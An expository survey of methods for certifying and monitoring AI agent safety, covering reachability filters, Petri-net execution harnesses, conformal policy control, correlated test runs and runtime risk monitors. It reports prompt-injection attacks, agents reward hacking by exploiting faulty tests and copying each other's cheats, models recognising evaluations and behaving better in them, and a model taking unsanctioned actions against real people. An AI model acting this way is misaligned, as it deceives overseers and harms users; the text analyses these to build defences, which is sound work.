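V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Because V is a minimum, large margins at other times can't offset a small one. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving can compensate for a crash.

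Reinforcement learning estimates a related function Q, which gives the value of taking action a and then doing everything possible to stay safe. The training target is

(1 − γ) ℓ′ + γ min(ℓ′, max Q′),

where ℓ′ is the margin after the action, max Q′ is the value of the best action after that, and γ is 0.99. Without the discount factor γ, the repeated updates might not converge. This one function provides the whole filter. The monitor checks whether Q is positive for the proposed action, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q.

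ReGuard is a Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned to output Q from a text description of the situation. It doesn't need access to the weights of the agent it guards, so one filter can serve several agents.

In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each model in the table controlled the car for the whole drive, so the figures measure how well the model works as a fallback policy.

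| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The best filter also failed in 13.2% of runs, so failure may have been unavoidable from some starting positions. Even so, a failure rate of 18.8% is far too high for most uses.

ReGuard's errors as a monitor are more worrying. It approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but also 44% of those from which it could not (a true-negative rate of 0.56). Pandya and colleagues explain that the filter overestimates its ability to recover. GPT-5 had the opposite problem as a monitor, catching 92% of the unsafe actions but approving only 2% of the safe ones.

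In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The one-billion-parameter model that ReGuard is based on succeeded with five. By the binomial bound, one failure in eight trials shows only that the violation probability is below about 47%, at 95% confidence. The two-cart difference between ReGuard and its base model is too small to show that the training helped.

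All these models are old by late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show what current ones can do. The lasting contribution is the method, which uses the observed outcomes of actions to learn when failure becomes unavoidable. It requires a simulator with reliable outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. A company could still freeze the agent and filter, then certify the combination with test runs, as it would any other policy.

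### Why refusals and one-step checks can fail

Most guardrails for language models have no fallback policy except refusal. Refusing is safe only if doing nothing keeps the system in a safe set. That is true of a shopping agent that hasn't yet ordered anything, but not of a car heading for an obstacle or an agent that has moved half of a customer database.

Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next driving action would cause a crash. Its only response was to stop, which ended the simulation before the crash. It therefore had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails they compared, but a real car would have kept moving. Runs reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail.

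Giving this classifier a good fallback policy barely helped, even though the fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The classifier raised an alarm only when the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard learned its monitor together with its fallback policy, so it tended to intervene while the fallback could still work.

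A fallback can be weaker still when it has to act through a person. In another test, ReGuard wrote advice for a simulated driver, played by a language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action each time, and its advice reduced the driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. Another simulated driver, which did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, failed in 57.1% of runs with advice and 67.8% without it.

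Looking ahead also helps less if the forecasts are poor. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on office workflows and household tasks. A language model predicted the consequences of each proposed action, and the guardrail sent risky actions back to the agent for revision. Each cell shows the score out of 100 without the guardrail, then with it.

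| Agent | Office: kept to the rules | Office: task completion | Household: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The guardrail improved rule-following in all four office tests, but it improved safe completion in only one of the four household tests. With it, the agent used about six times as many tokens as without it in the office tests and three times as many in the household tests. Forecasts of later steps were much less reliable than forecasts of the next step.

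The office gains may have had little to do with the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen irrelevant text instead of forecasts, its rule-following score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, rule-following reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so tests of a filter should report task completion as well. They should also compare the filter with one that receives scrambled forecasts.

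### Rules about actions that a program can enforce exactly

The purchasing agent's overdraft limit has to be probabilistic because the final bill arrives after the agent has acted. If suppliers quoted binding prices, a simple program could refuse every purchase larger than the balance, and the agent would never overdraw. A simple program can also enforce any rule whose violations can be detected from the proposed action and the record of earlier ones, such as "test before deploying" or "use each approval only once".

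Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, enforce such rules with a *Petri net*. The net consists of places that hold marks and actions that consume and produce them. When a manager approves a deployment, the net adds a mark to the approval place. A deployment consumes that mark. The number of unspent approvals is therefore

initial approvals + approvals given − deployments,

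and it can't fall below zero. An attacker who hides "deploy immediately" in a document may persuade the language model, but without a mark the program refuses the call, whatever the wording. A stored flag that reads "approved" would be weaker, because the agent could use it repeatedly. A mark can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved software, which prevents the agent from using the approval for something else.

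An *execution harness* is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It carries out a call only if the call matches a known action, a separate validator accepts its arguments, the required marks are present, and a *supervisor* permits it. The supervisor blocks actions that are allowed now but could lead to a forbidden state later. A computer designs the supervisor by starting with all the states that aren't forbidden. It then repeatedly removes any state from which an event outside the agent's control could lead to a forbidden or removed state, or from which the task can no longer finish, until no more states need to be removed. The result is a safe set like the one a predictive filter maintains, but a computer can find it exactly when the model is finite.

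In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent releases software, and an incident may freeze all releases at any time. If a release goes live automatically once started, it can go live during a freeze that began after it started. Their computation showed that no safe supervisor could permit any release under this design. Improving the language model would not have fixed this fault, because it lay in the deployment process. Adding a separate "publish" step, which the supervisor can refuse, fixed it.

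The guarantee covers every sequence of proposals and outside events, and it involves no ε or β. It carries over to the real system under four assumptions:

- The net starts in a state that matches reality.
- Each real step changes the net in the corresponding way.
- The forbidden states include everything the company considers unsafe.
- No action or outside event bypasses the harness.

Gu and Zhu think the interface that translates calls into actions is the most error-prone part. If it treats deleting a production database as deleting a test copy, the proof is useless.

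They also simulated an agent that sometimes obeyed an injected instruction to deploy. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployments at any injection rate up to 50%. With a classifier that looked for injected instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even when no instructions were injected, because the agent sometimes deployed too early by mistake. The harness's design rules out unauthorised deployments, so the simulation adds little evidence that it prevents them. The agent was also a script that always continued after a refusal, whereas a language model might give up.

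Refusals cost money too, because the agent has to propose again. Suppose an agent chooses a certain route half the time, and 99% of its proposals on that route are forbidden. The most permissive safe supervisor allows the route and then refuses an average of 49.5 proposals per task. A stricter supervisor that blocks the route is equally safe and refuses an average of only one.

A filter can also suggest a correction. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the policy forbids a call, the system either tells the agent which rule it broke or searches for a similar call that preserves the user's intent and proves that the policy allows it. In tests with five Qwen models, the unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and the guarded ones made none. Explaining the broken rule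 to the agent did not significantly change task success.

Exact enforcement covers only what the rules describe. Gu and Zhu's net doesn't detect a backdoor in an approved patch, or confidential data in a message the agent is allowed to send. For the purchasing agent, a net can guarantee that every payment has its own approval, but the harness will let through a payment to a fraudulent supplier if a manager approves it.

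## When deployment differs from the data

An execution harness can enforce only rules that a program can check. For everything else, the company still depends on certificates from test runs, which assume that test runs and later runs are i.i.d. This assumption can fail if the environment changes after the tests, if the company changes the policy, if runs influence one another, or if an agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

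### A changed environment

Suppose the network that always overdraws with foreign-currency suppliers also overdraws in 2% of other runs. When 1% of runs involve such a supplier, the overall risk is 3.0%, and a long enough test will certify that the network meets the company's 5% limit. The company then opens an office abroad, and the share of runs involving these suppliers rises to 10%. The risk is now 11.8%, although the network and the suppliers behave as before.

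The old and new mixes of runs are 9 percentage points apart in total variation. The bound for errors in a learned model also applies to this change and gives 3.0% + 9% = 12%, which is almost the true figure. But the company would have to know the size of the change to use the bound.

Waymo's driverless taxis had an excellent average record in 2026 but failed repeatedly in one kind of situation. By the end of June, they had driven more than 270 million miles. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes involving its cars and about 1,025 for human drivers.

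On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. The department called the problem an imminent hazard to public safety, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide.

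The crash record and the ban are compatible. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and the cars have injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate. In 270 million miles, they would drive 2,700 miles through closures and have about 0.2 injury crashes there, too few to detect among 185. The count also excludes incursions that injure no one.

The record may also be a poor guide to freeways in general. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. In an earlier version of its safety page, Waymo describes its human benchmarks as surface-street benchmarks. The regulator was right to act on the incidents instead of the average, because a low average doesn't limit the risk to people working inside a closure.

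### A changed policy

When the company retrains the network, it knows something it doesn't know about a changing market, namely how likely each policy is to take each action. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and π₁(a|x) the same probability for the new policy. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x, and let the loss ℓ(x, a) be the probability that the action leads to a violation. Multiplying and dividing by π₀ gives

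Σ p(x) π₁(a|x) ℓ(x, a) = Σ p(x) π₀(a|x) × [π₁(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × ℓ(x, a),

where the sums run over all situations and actions. The left-hand side is the risk of the new policy. The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's behaviour, with each action weighted by how much more or less likely it has become. The company can therefore estimate the new risk from old records, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take.

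For example, the old policy placed 200 large orders, of which eight overdrew the account, and 1,800 small orders, of which nine did. Its risk per purchase was 0.85%. The new policy places large orders 20% of the time instead of 10%, so each old large order counts twice and each small one 0.89 times. The weighted total is 24 overdrafts in 2,000 purchases, or 1.2%.

If the new policy is never more than c times as likely as the old one to take an action, no weight exceeds c, and the risk of one step is at most c times the old risk. In the example, c is 2, so the company could have concluded that the new risk is at most 1.7% without any weighting.

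The bound is much weaker for a whole run. The probability of a complete history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving one ratio of action probabilities for each step. Over H steps, risk can therefore grow by a factor of at most c^H. With c = 1.1 and 50 steps, that factor is about 117.

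Some policies reach this bound. Suppose the account overdraws only if the agent picks the more expensive of two suppliers at all 50 steps. The old policy picks that supplier with probability 0.9 at each step, so it overdraws in 0.5% of runs. The new policy picks it with probability 0.99, only 1.1 times as often, but overdraws in 60.5% of runs. If the risk from each purchase doesn't depend on earlier steps, however, the expected number of overdrafts rises by at most 10%. A company that doesn't know which case it faces, and wants the risk at most to double over 50 steps, can't let any action become more than 1.014 times as likely as under the old policy at any step.

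### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the reweighting identity to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one. Their method, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts with a safe policy π₀ whose risk is acceptable and an optimised policy π₁ whose risk is unknown. It mixes the two by capping the optimised policy's probabilities at c times the safe policy's:

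new policy ∝ min(π₁(a|x), c π₀(a|x)).

(The paper writes β for the cap, which has nothing to do with confidence failure.) A very small c gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the safe policy, record its actions and losses, and keep some of the records out of training for calibration.
2. Start with the smallest cap. Reweight the calibration records to estimate the loss under the capped policy, and add an allowance for the next, unseen action by assuming that it has the largest possible loss and weight.
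3. Raise the cap in small steps until this estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α, then use the last cap before that. If even the smallest cap fails, keep the safe policy.
4. To act, draw an action from the optimised policy. Accept it with probability c π₀/π₁, or always if that ratio is above 1. If it is rejected, draw again.

Step 3 has to start at the safe end and move upwards because the loss may rise and fall as the cap changes. If the designer instead checked every cap and picked the largest one that seemed acceptable, the choice would favour caps whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

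Suppose the safe policy places large orders 10% of the time, the optimised policy does so 60% of the time, and the cap is 2. Step 4 accepts every small order but only one large order in three, so a third of the accepted orders are large. This is more than twice the safe policy's 10% because the capped probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With the overdraft rates from the earlier example, the risk per purchase is 1.7%, compared with 0.85% for the safe policy and 2.6% for the optimised one.

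The guarantee limits the expected loss of the next action to

α + max(α, B − α) s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s is a measure of stability. It is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record takes the place of another. With α = 5% and B = 1, the limit is 5.95% if s is 1%, but 14.5% if s is 10%. The result is therefore close to the user's tolerance only if no single record matters much.

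If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a violation. But as in basic conformal calibration, this probability is an average over situations and possible calibration sets. The guarantee also covers only one action at a time, so the risk over a long run has to be calculated separately.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy meets the tolerance, that the loss is bounded, and that the distribution of situations does not change. The designer must be able to compute the probability of any action under each policy, and no policy may rule out an action that another can take. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute because they involve every possible ordering of the records. The experiments use approximations, so they show how the method performs, but the proof does not strictly cover them.

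One of the three main experiments tests only the underlying statistical method, without controlling a policy. The method filters claims from a language model's answers to medical questions to limit the share of remaining claims that are false. A stricter filter can raise this share. For example, removing two true claims from a set of four with one false claim raises the false share from 25% to 50%. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the false share was at or below every target, and the method retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

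The second experiment controls a program that chooses which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and health care. Some records are off limits, with a tolerance of 20%. The method stayed within that tolerance while the program's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unconstrained program.

In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. With a tolerance above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. This is useful for a laboratory, where the only harm from a failed proposal is lost time. It doesn't show that control would also improve performance at the 5% or 0.1% limits that people set for serious harms.

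### Runs that influence one another

If test runs come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together, they contain less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose n runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. Each run is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The runs are then worth only

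n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 84 coding agents in most conditions, six on each of 14 problems. In one of these conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 broke no rules in 84 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.3% at β = 1%. If runs on the same problem have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 84 runs give only as much information as 24 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 17%. If agents on the same problem always behave alike, the effective number of runs is 14 and the bound is 28%.

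Dependence between agents' failures also matters after deployment. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% risk of failing, ten fail on average. If the failures are independent, more than 20 failures are rare. But if the agents fail only when a faulty document misleads them all, which has a 1% chance of happening, then there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

The failure rate can also change when agents see each other's work. Vaid studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each problem came with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any problem they couldn't solve. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

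| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. The effect also carried over to a second problem, where agents could not see teammates' work. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

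A certificate based on agents working alone would therefore be nearly useless for a team. Even if each agent has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, a team of 16 has a 69% chance that at least one member cheats, and the others can then copy the cheat. Vaid's teams started at 33%, and a further experiment traced this higher rate to one sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

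Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Although the experiment involved thousands of agents, it tested only two problems, so it is weak evidence of how often cheating spreads on programming problems in general.

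The experiments changed little besides what agents saw, so they are strong evidence of a causal effect. It is less certain how common the effect is, because one OpenAI model supplied about four fifths of the agents, every task contained a faulty test, and most experiments planted the first cheat. But a cheat can also arise and spread without being planted. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that when Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, one agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the exploit.

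The company can handle this kind of dependence by counting each run of the whole team as one test. If 90 team runs contain no violations, it can certify at β = 1% that at most 5% of team runs contain a violation. For a team of 256 agents, that means 23,040 individual agent runs. The 90 team runs are independent only if the teams share no memory or documents with one another.

### Agents that recognise a test

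Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it fails in 0.5% of them, however many the company runs. If it recognises all of them, 4,600 tests without a failure will certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% at β = 1%, while the real rate is still 10%. The certificate is correct for tests, but a larger sample only tightens the bound on the failure rate in tests, not in deployment.

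In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The institute examined an incident in which an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity evaluation, then tested several models in simulated versions of such evaluations. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less often, but they also recognised much more often that the purpose was to test their conduct. The institute therefore could not confidently attribute the lower rates to real improvement rather than to the models recognising the test.

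A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people. But that belief can be wrong. In the original incident, the model described the real people it was targeting as simulated.

If the company knew that the agent recognises at most a fraction q of tests and behaves in the others as it does in deployment, the company could divide the certified rate by 1 − q. A limit of 0.1% would become 2% for q = 95% and 10% for q = 99%. But q is hard to measure. One model that Järviniemi and colleagues tested rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test, but it identified the test's purpose far more often when they asked it afterwards.

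Testers can instead try to make q small. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models tried could reliably tell from real deployment data. A more capable model may be able to, so testers would need to repeat this check for each new model. Auditing a random sample of real runs avoids the problem as long as the agent can't tell which runs will be audited, but it finds violations only after they have happened.

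### Repairs and their assumptions

*Recalibration* means collecting new runs after a change and computing the certificate again. It assumes that the change is over and that conditions will stay the same until the next calibration. At ten runs a day, the 90 clean runs needed for a 5% limit take nine days to collect. If the market changes every week, each certificate is out of date by the time it is computed. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring the data for signs of a shift. This can help the company decide when to recalibrate, but it doesn't make the old certificate valid in the meantime.

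*Weighting* reuses old runs but requires the ratio of each run's new probability to its old one. The company knows its own policy's part of this ratio but must estimate the environment's. Suppose 500 old runs include five with a foreign-currency supplier, and the share of such runs rises from 1% to 10%. Each of the five then gets a weight of ten, so the estimate for a tenth of all future runs depends on five observations. If the old data contain no such runs, weighting cannot account for them. Long runs make the weights extreme even when the ratios are known. In the example with two suppliers and 50 steps, 10,000 runs of the old policy are only about as informative as 134 runs of the new one.

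*Adaptive conformal methods* give up the assumption of a fixed distribution and adjust a threshold after every run. A version for the purchasing agent would change its reserve r according to

r_{t+1} = r_t + γ(v_t − ε),

where v_t is 1 if run t overdraws and 0 otherwise. With ε = 5% and γ = 1, an overdraft raises the reserve by 0.95, and a clean run lowers it by 0.05. Adding up these changes over T runs shows that the fraction of runs with an overdraft is exactly

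ε + (r_{T+1} − r_1)/(γT).

If the reserve always stays between 0 and 30, this fraction is within 3 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 runs and within 0.3 points after 10,000, however prices behave.

This works only if the company detects every overdraft before the next run and can afford a reserve high enough to prevent overdrafts in the worst conditions. The company must also be able to tolerate the overdrafts the method learns from. The guarantee covers only the long-run fraction, so the overdrafts may all come in one month.

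*Wider uncertainty sets* protect a plan against change only if the change stays inside the set. The moment set that Tan and colleagues use, for example, covers changes in the shape of the noise distribution but not in its mean. Suppose inflation raises the average overrun from 0 to 1 per purchase. Ten purchases then cost 10 more on average, which leaves 3.8 of the 13.8 reserved under Cantelli's margin. The agent overdraws in about 12% of runs if the overruns are Gaussian, and in up to 41% if they are not. The company could have allowed for any average overrun up to 1, but it would then have had to reserve 23.8, nearly a quarter of the budget, even in years without inflation.

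## Estimating and rationing risk in language-model agents

A certificate based on past runs cannot show that the current run is going wrong, so several groups have built monitors that estimate an agent's risk while it works and intervene when the estimate gets too high. Most of these monitors are for language-model agents, which read text and act by calling tools such as a search engine, a mail program or a payment service.

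### The control problem for an agent that calls tools

Suppose the company replaces its purchasing network with an agent of this kind. The agent gets a shopping list and a balance of 100, reads suppliers' web pages and emails, and pays through a payment tool. The terms of control theory still apply, but each is harder to define precisely.

| Term | For the tool-calling agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
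| State | The balance, the open orders and everything the model has read so far | No short summary is sure to contain what matters |
| Action | A tool call with its arguments, such as a payee and an amount | Nobody can list all the possible calls |
| Disturbance | Bills, emails and web pages, and the randomness in the model's own output | An attacker can write text meant to steer the agent |
| Constraint | No overdraft, no payment to a stranger's account, nothing the company would object to | The last condition needs a judge |
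| Horizon | The number of tool calls until the task ends | The agent itself decides when to stop |

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) represents these elements as one system of equations, with separate variables for the agent's memory, its delayed tool outputs, its goals and how its components fit together. It ranks agents by how much of their own control system they can change during a run. At level 1, the policy is fixed. At level 2, the agent has a memory and can adjust its parameters. At level 3, it chooses among tools and strategies, at level 4 it rearranges its own workflow, and at level 5 it revises its goals.

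Most of the control theory in the earlier sections assumes level 1. The purchasing agent is at least at level 3, since it chooses which tools to use. Control engineers know how to keep a system stable when its parameters change slowly or when it rarely switches strategies. Eslami and Yu point out that two such changes that are harmless alone can destabilise the system together. Their conditions concern stability, not the probability of breaking a constraint. Eslami and Yu also set linguistic ambiguity to zero and leave it for later work, although misread instructions are likely to cause this agent trouble.

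### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

ProbGuard, a monitor first called Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that a run will eventually break a constraint, whereas ReGuard scores how close a run will come to failure. For ProbGuard, the designer writes a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the balance is below 20" or "the supplier has changed its bank details". Each combination of answers is one state of a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. It adds a small constant to the count of every transition the designer considers possible, so that a rare transition missing from the records doesn't get probability zero.

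Suppose the chain for the purchasing agent has two working states. From "comfortable", the agent stays comfortable with probability 70%, moves to "low" with probability 10% and finishes safely with probability 20%. From "low", it stays low with probability 40%, recovers with probability 30%, finishes safely with probability 20% and overdraws with probability 10%. If a and b are the chances of an eventual overdraft from the two states, then

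a = 0.7a + 0.1b and b = 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.1,

so a is 6.7% and b is 20%. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the balance becomes low. It can stop the run, ask a person to look, or tell the language model why the situation is risky and ask it to reconsider.

If the chain is right and the monitor always stops the run, the threshold also limits the risk of the whole run. A run that starts above the threshold stops at once, and a run that starts below it would have a risk below the threshold even without the monitor. Asking the model to reconsider does not guarantee this limit, because the model may continue anyway.

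The ProbGuard paper tests its system on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model and compares it with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces fixed rules.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| ProbGuard, stop at 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
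| ProbGuard, reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

When ProbGuard stopped runs, the share of unsafe runs stayed below the threshold each time. When it asked the model to reconsider, 14.1% of runs were unsafe despite the 10% threshold. AgentSpec's fixed rules led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at a 50% threshold. Stopping at a 10% threshold was much safer than the fixed rules, but the robot completed only about a sixth as many tasks.

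In seven simulated traffic scenarios, ProbGuard with a 30% threshold predicted every violation, between 0.8 and 38.7 seconds ahead. With a 70% threshold, it predicted the violation in only one scenario. The early warnings are less impressive because a 30% threshold also raises the alarm in ordinary driving. In one of the collision scenarios, the estimated risk was already 41.6% when the car was moving and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority was ahead of it.

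The estimates also need a lot of data. For an example chain with ten states, the developers ask for about 1,090 observed transitions from a state to get an error of at most 5 percentage points at β = 1%. Their formula is the standard one for a single transition probability, but small errors in these probabilities can produce a large error in the eventual risk. For example, if each step ends the run safely with probability 8% and in a violation with probability 2%, the eventual risk is 20%. If both probabilities are estimated at 5%, each estimate is off by only 3 percentage points, but the predicted risk is 50%.

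The Markov assumption probably fits a purchasing agent less well than it fits a car. Two runs with the same balance and the same supplier get the same risk estimate even if the agent has read a fraudulent email in one of them, unless one of the designer's conditions covers the email. ProbGuard leaves office and banking agents out of its tests, on the grounds that the existing benchmarks for them contain too little randomness.

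### A budget for the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, replace the probability of a violation with a cost. A set of rules and a language model together score how dangerous each tool call looks, given its arguments and what has happened so far. The whole run gets one budget, and the costs of past steps reduce it. For each new step, the method works as follows:

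1. Take the action the agent proposes and sample several possible outputs for it from the agent's own language model.
2. Score each output, sort the scores, and keep the worst ones. The paper recommends roughly the worst 5%.
3. Average these scores, with more weight on the higher ones. With equal weights, this would be conditional value-at-risk.
4. If the average is below what remains of the budget, carry out the step. If it equals the remainder, carry out the step and then end the run.
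5. If it is higher, undo the step and ask the agent for a different action. After about three failed attempts, give a safe standard answer and stop.

The budget limits a score, so it doesn't by itself limit the probability of harm. Suppose the budget is 20, and each step has a 1% chance of scoring 90 and otherwise scores 0. That 1% makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes, so with equal weights the tail score is 90/5 = 18, and the method allows the step. If nothing goes wrong, the budget stays at 20 and the method allows the same risk again. After 50 steps, the chance that at least one has scored 90 is 39%. This is the same mistake as giving the purchasing agent a fresh 5% for every purchase. It matters less if the scorer deducts from the budget for every suspicious call, whether or not harm follows, because repeated risks then use up the budget.

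A few samples will also usually miss a rare outcome, and, as with a simulator, drawing more doesn't reveal outcomes the model leaves out. If the language model assigns almost no probability to a supplier being a fraud, even a large set of samples will probably not include the fraud.

Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions where the agent will read them. On one benchmark, compared with no defence, the method reduced the average success rate across four language models from 76.9% to 45.2% for attacks placed directly in the user's prompt, and from 48.6% to 29.7% for attacks hidden in tool outputs. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and left the share of completed tasks almost unchanged. These improvements are real, but the remaining success rates vary so much between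 benchmarks, from 45.2% to 1.4%, that the company can't rely on any of them for its own agent.

The paper also tests the method with one part removed at a time, and removing the shared budget weakens the defence most. With GPT-5.2, direct attacks then succeed 81.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% without any defence. Some other part of the setup must therefore make the agent easier to attack, so the experiment doesn't isolate the budget's contribution.

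A simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shared budget can even increase harm. CASEL multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by the estimated damage if it is. A search and a bank transfer may both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but only the transfer is hard to undo. For each call, CASEL carries it out, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person, whichever gives the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and cost. Each simulated run had 20 steps, and every method compared used the same amount of computing.

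| Method | Runs with a serious failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check the calls most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the calls with the highest expected harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 4.3% |

The budget did harm because early steps used it up. CASEL then had to check every later call, including harmless ones, and with total computing held constant, this left less for the calls that mattered. Part of the difference arose because the version with a budget referred only half as many actions to people. In this simulation the budget was added to a method that already checked each call, whereas in Pan and colleagues' method only the budget can reject a call. Together, the two results suggest that a company should limit total risk but not allocate its checks in the order calls arrive. The simulation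 relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so it can't show how much harm CASEL would prevent in practice.

CASEL can also certify a limit on the average harm from calls it carries out unchecked. With harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it needed 40,000 simulated runs to certify a limit of 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. Most of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is as conservative here as it was for testing imitation networks.

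### Separate limits for separate fields

An attacker's influence matters more in some fields of a tool call than in others. A supplier's email will normally affect the text of the agent's reply, but it should never determine which account receives a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on the average over all fields can hide complete failure in the few that matter.

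Let p be the share of fields that are *target* fields, such as payees and recipients. If at most a fraction α of all fields contain a violation, the violation rate among target fields can be as high as α/p, because all the violations may be in target fields. In the AgentDojo runs, about 12% of fields were targets, so an overall limit of 1% allowed a violation rate of about 8% among targets.

On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the researchers set an overall limit of 10% for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The measured rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked target field contained a violation. With a separate limit for target fields, none did. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 10.5% of target fields contained a violation under an overall limit of 10%, and none did under separate limits.

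The method assigns every field a role, such as target, credential, command or content. It then scores how much more the field's value resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's own request. A field passes if its score is at or below a threshold. For each role, the designer collects n past fields, marks those in which an attacker changed the value, and picks the highest threshold for which

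(violations that would pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

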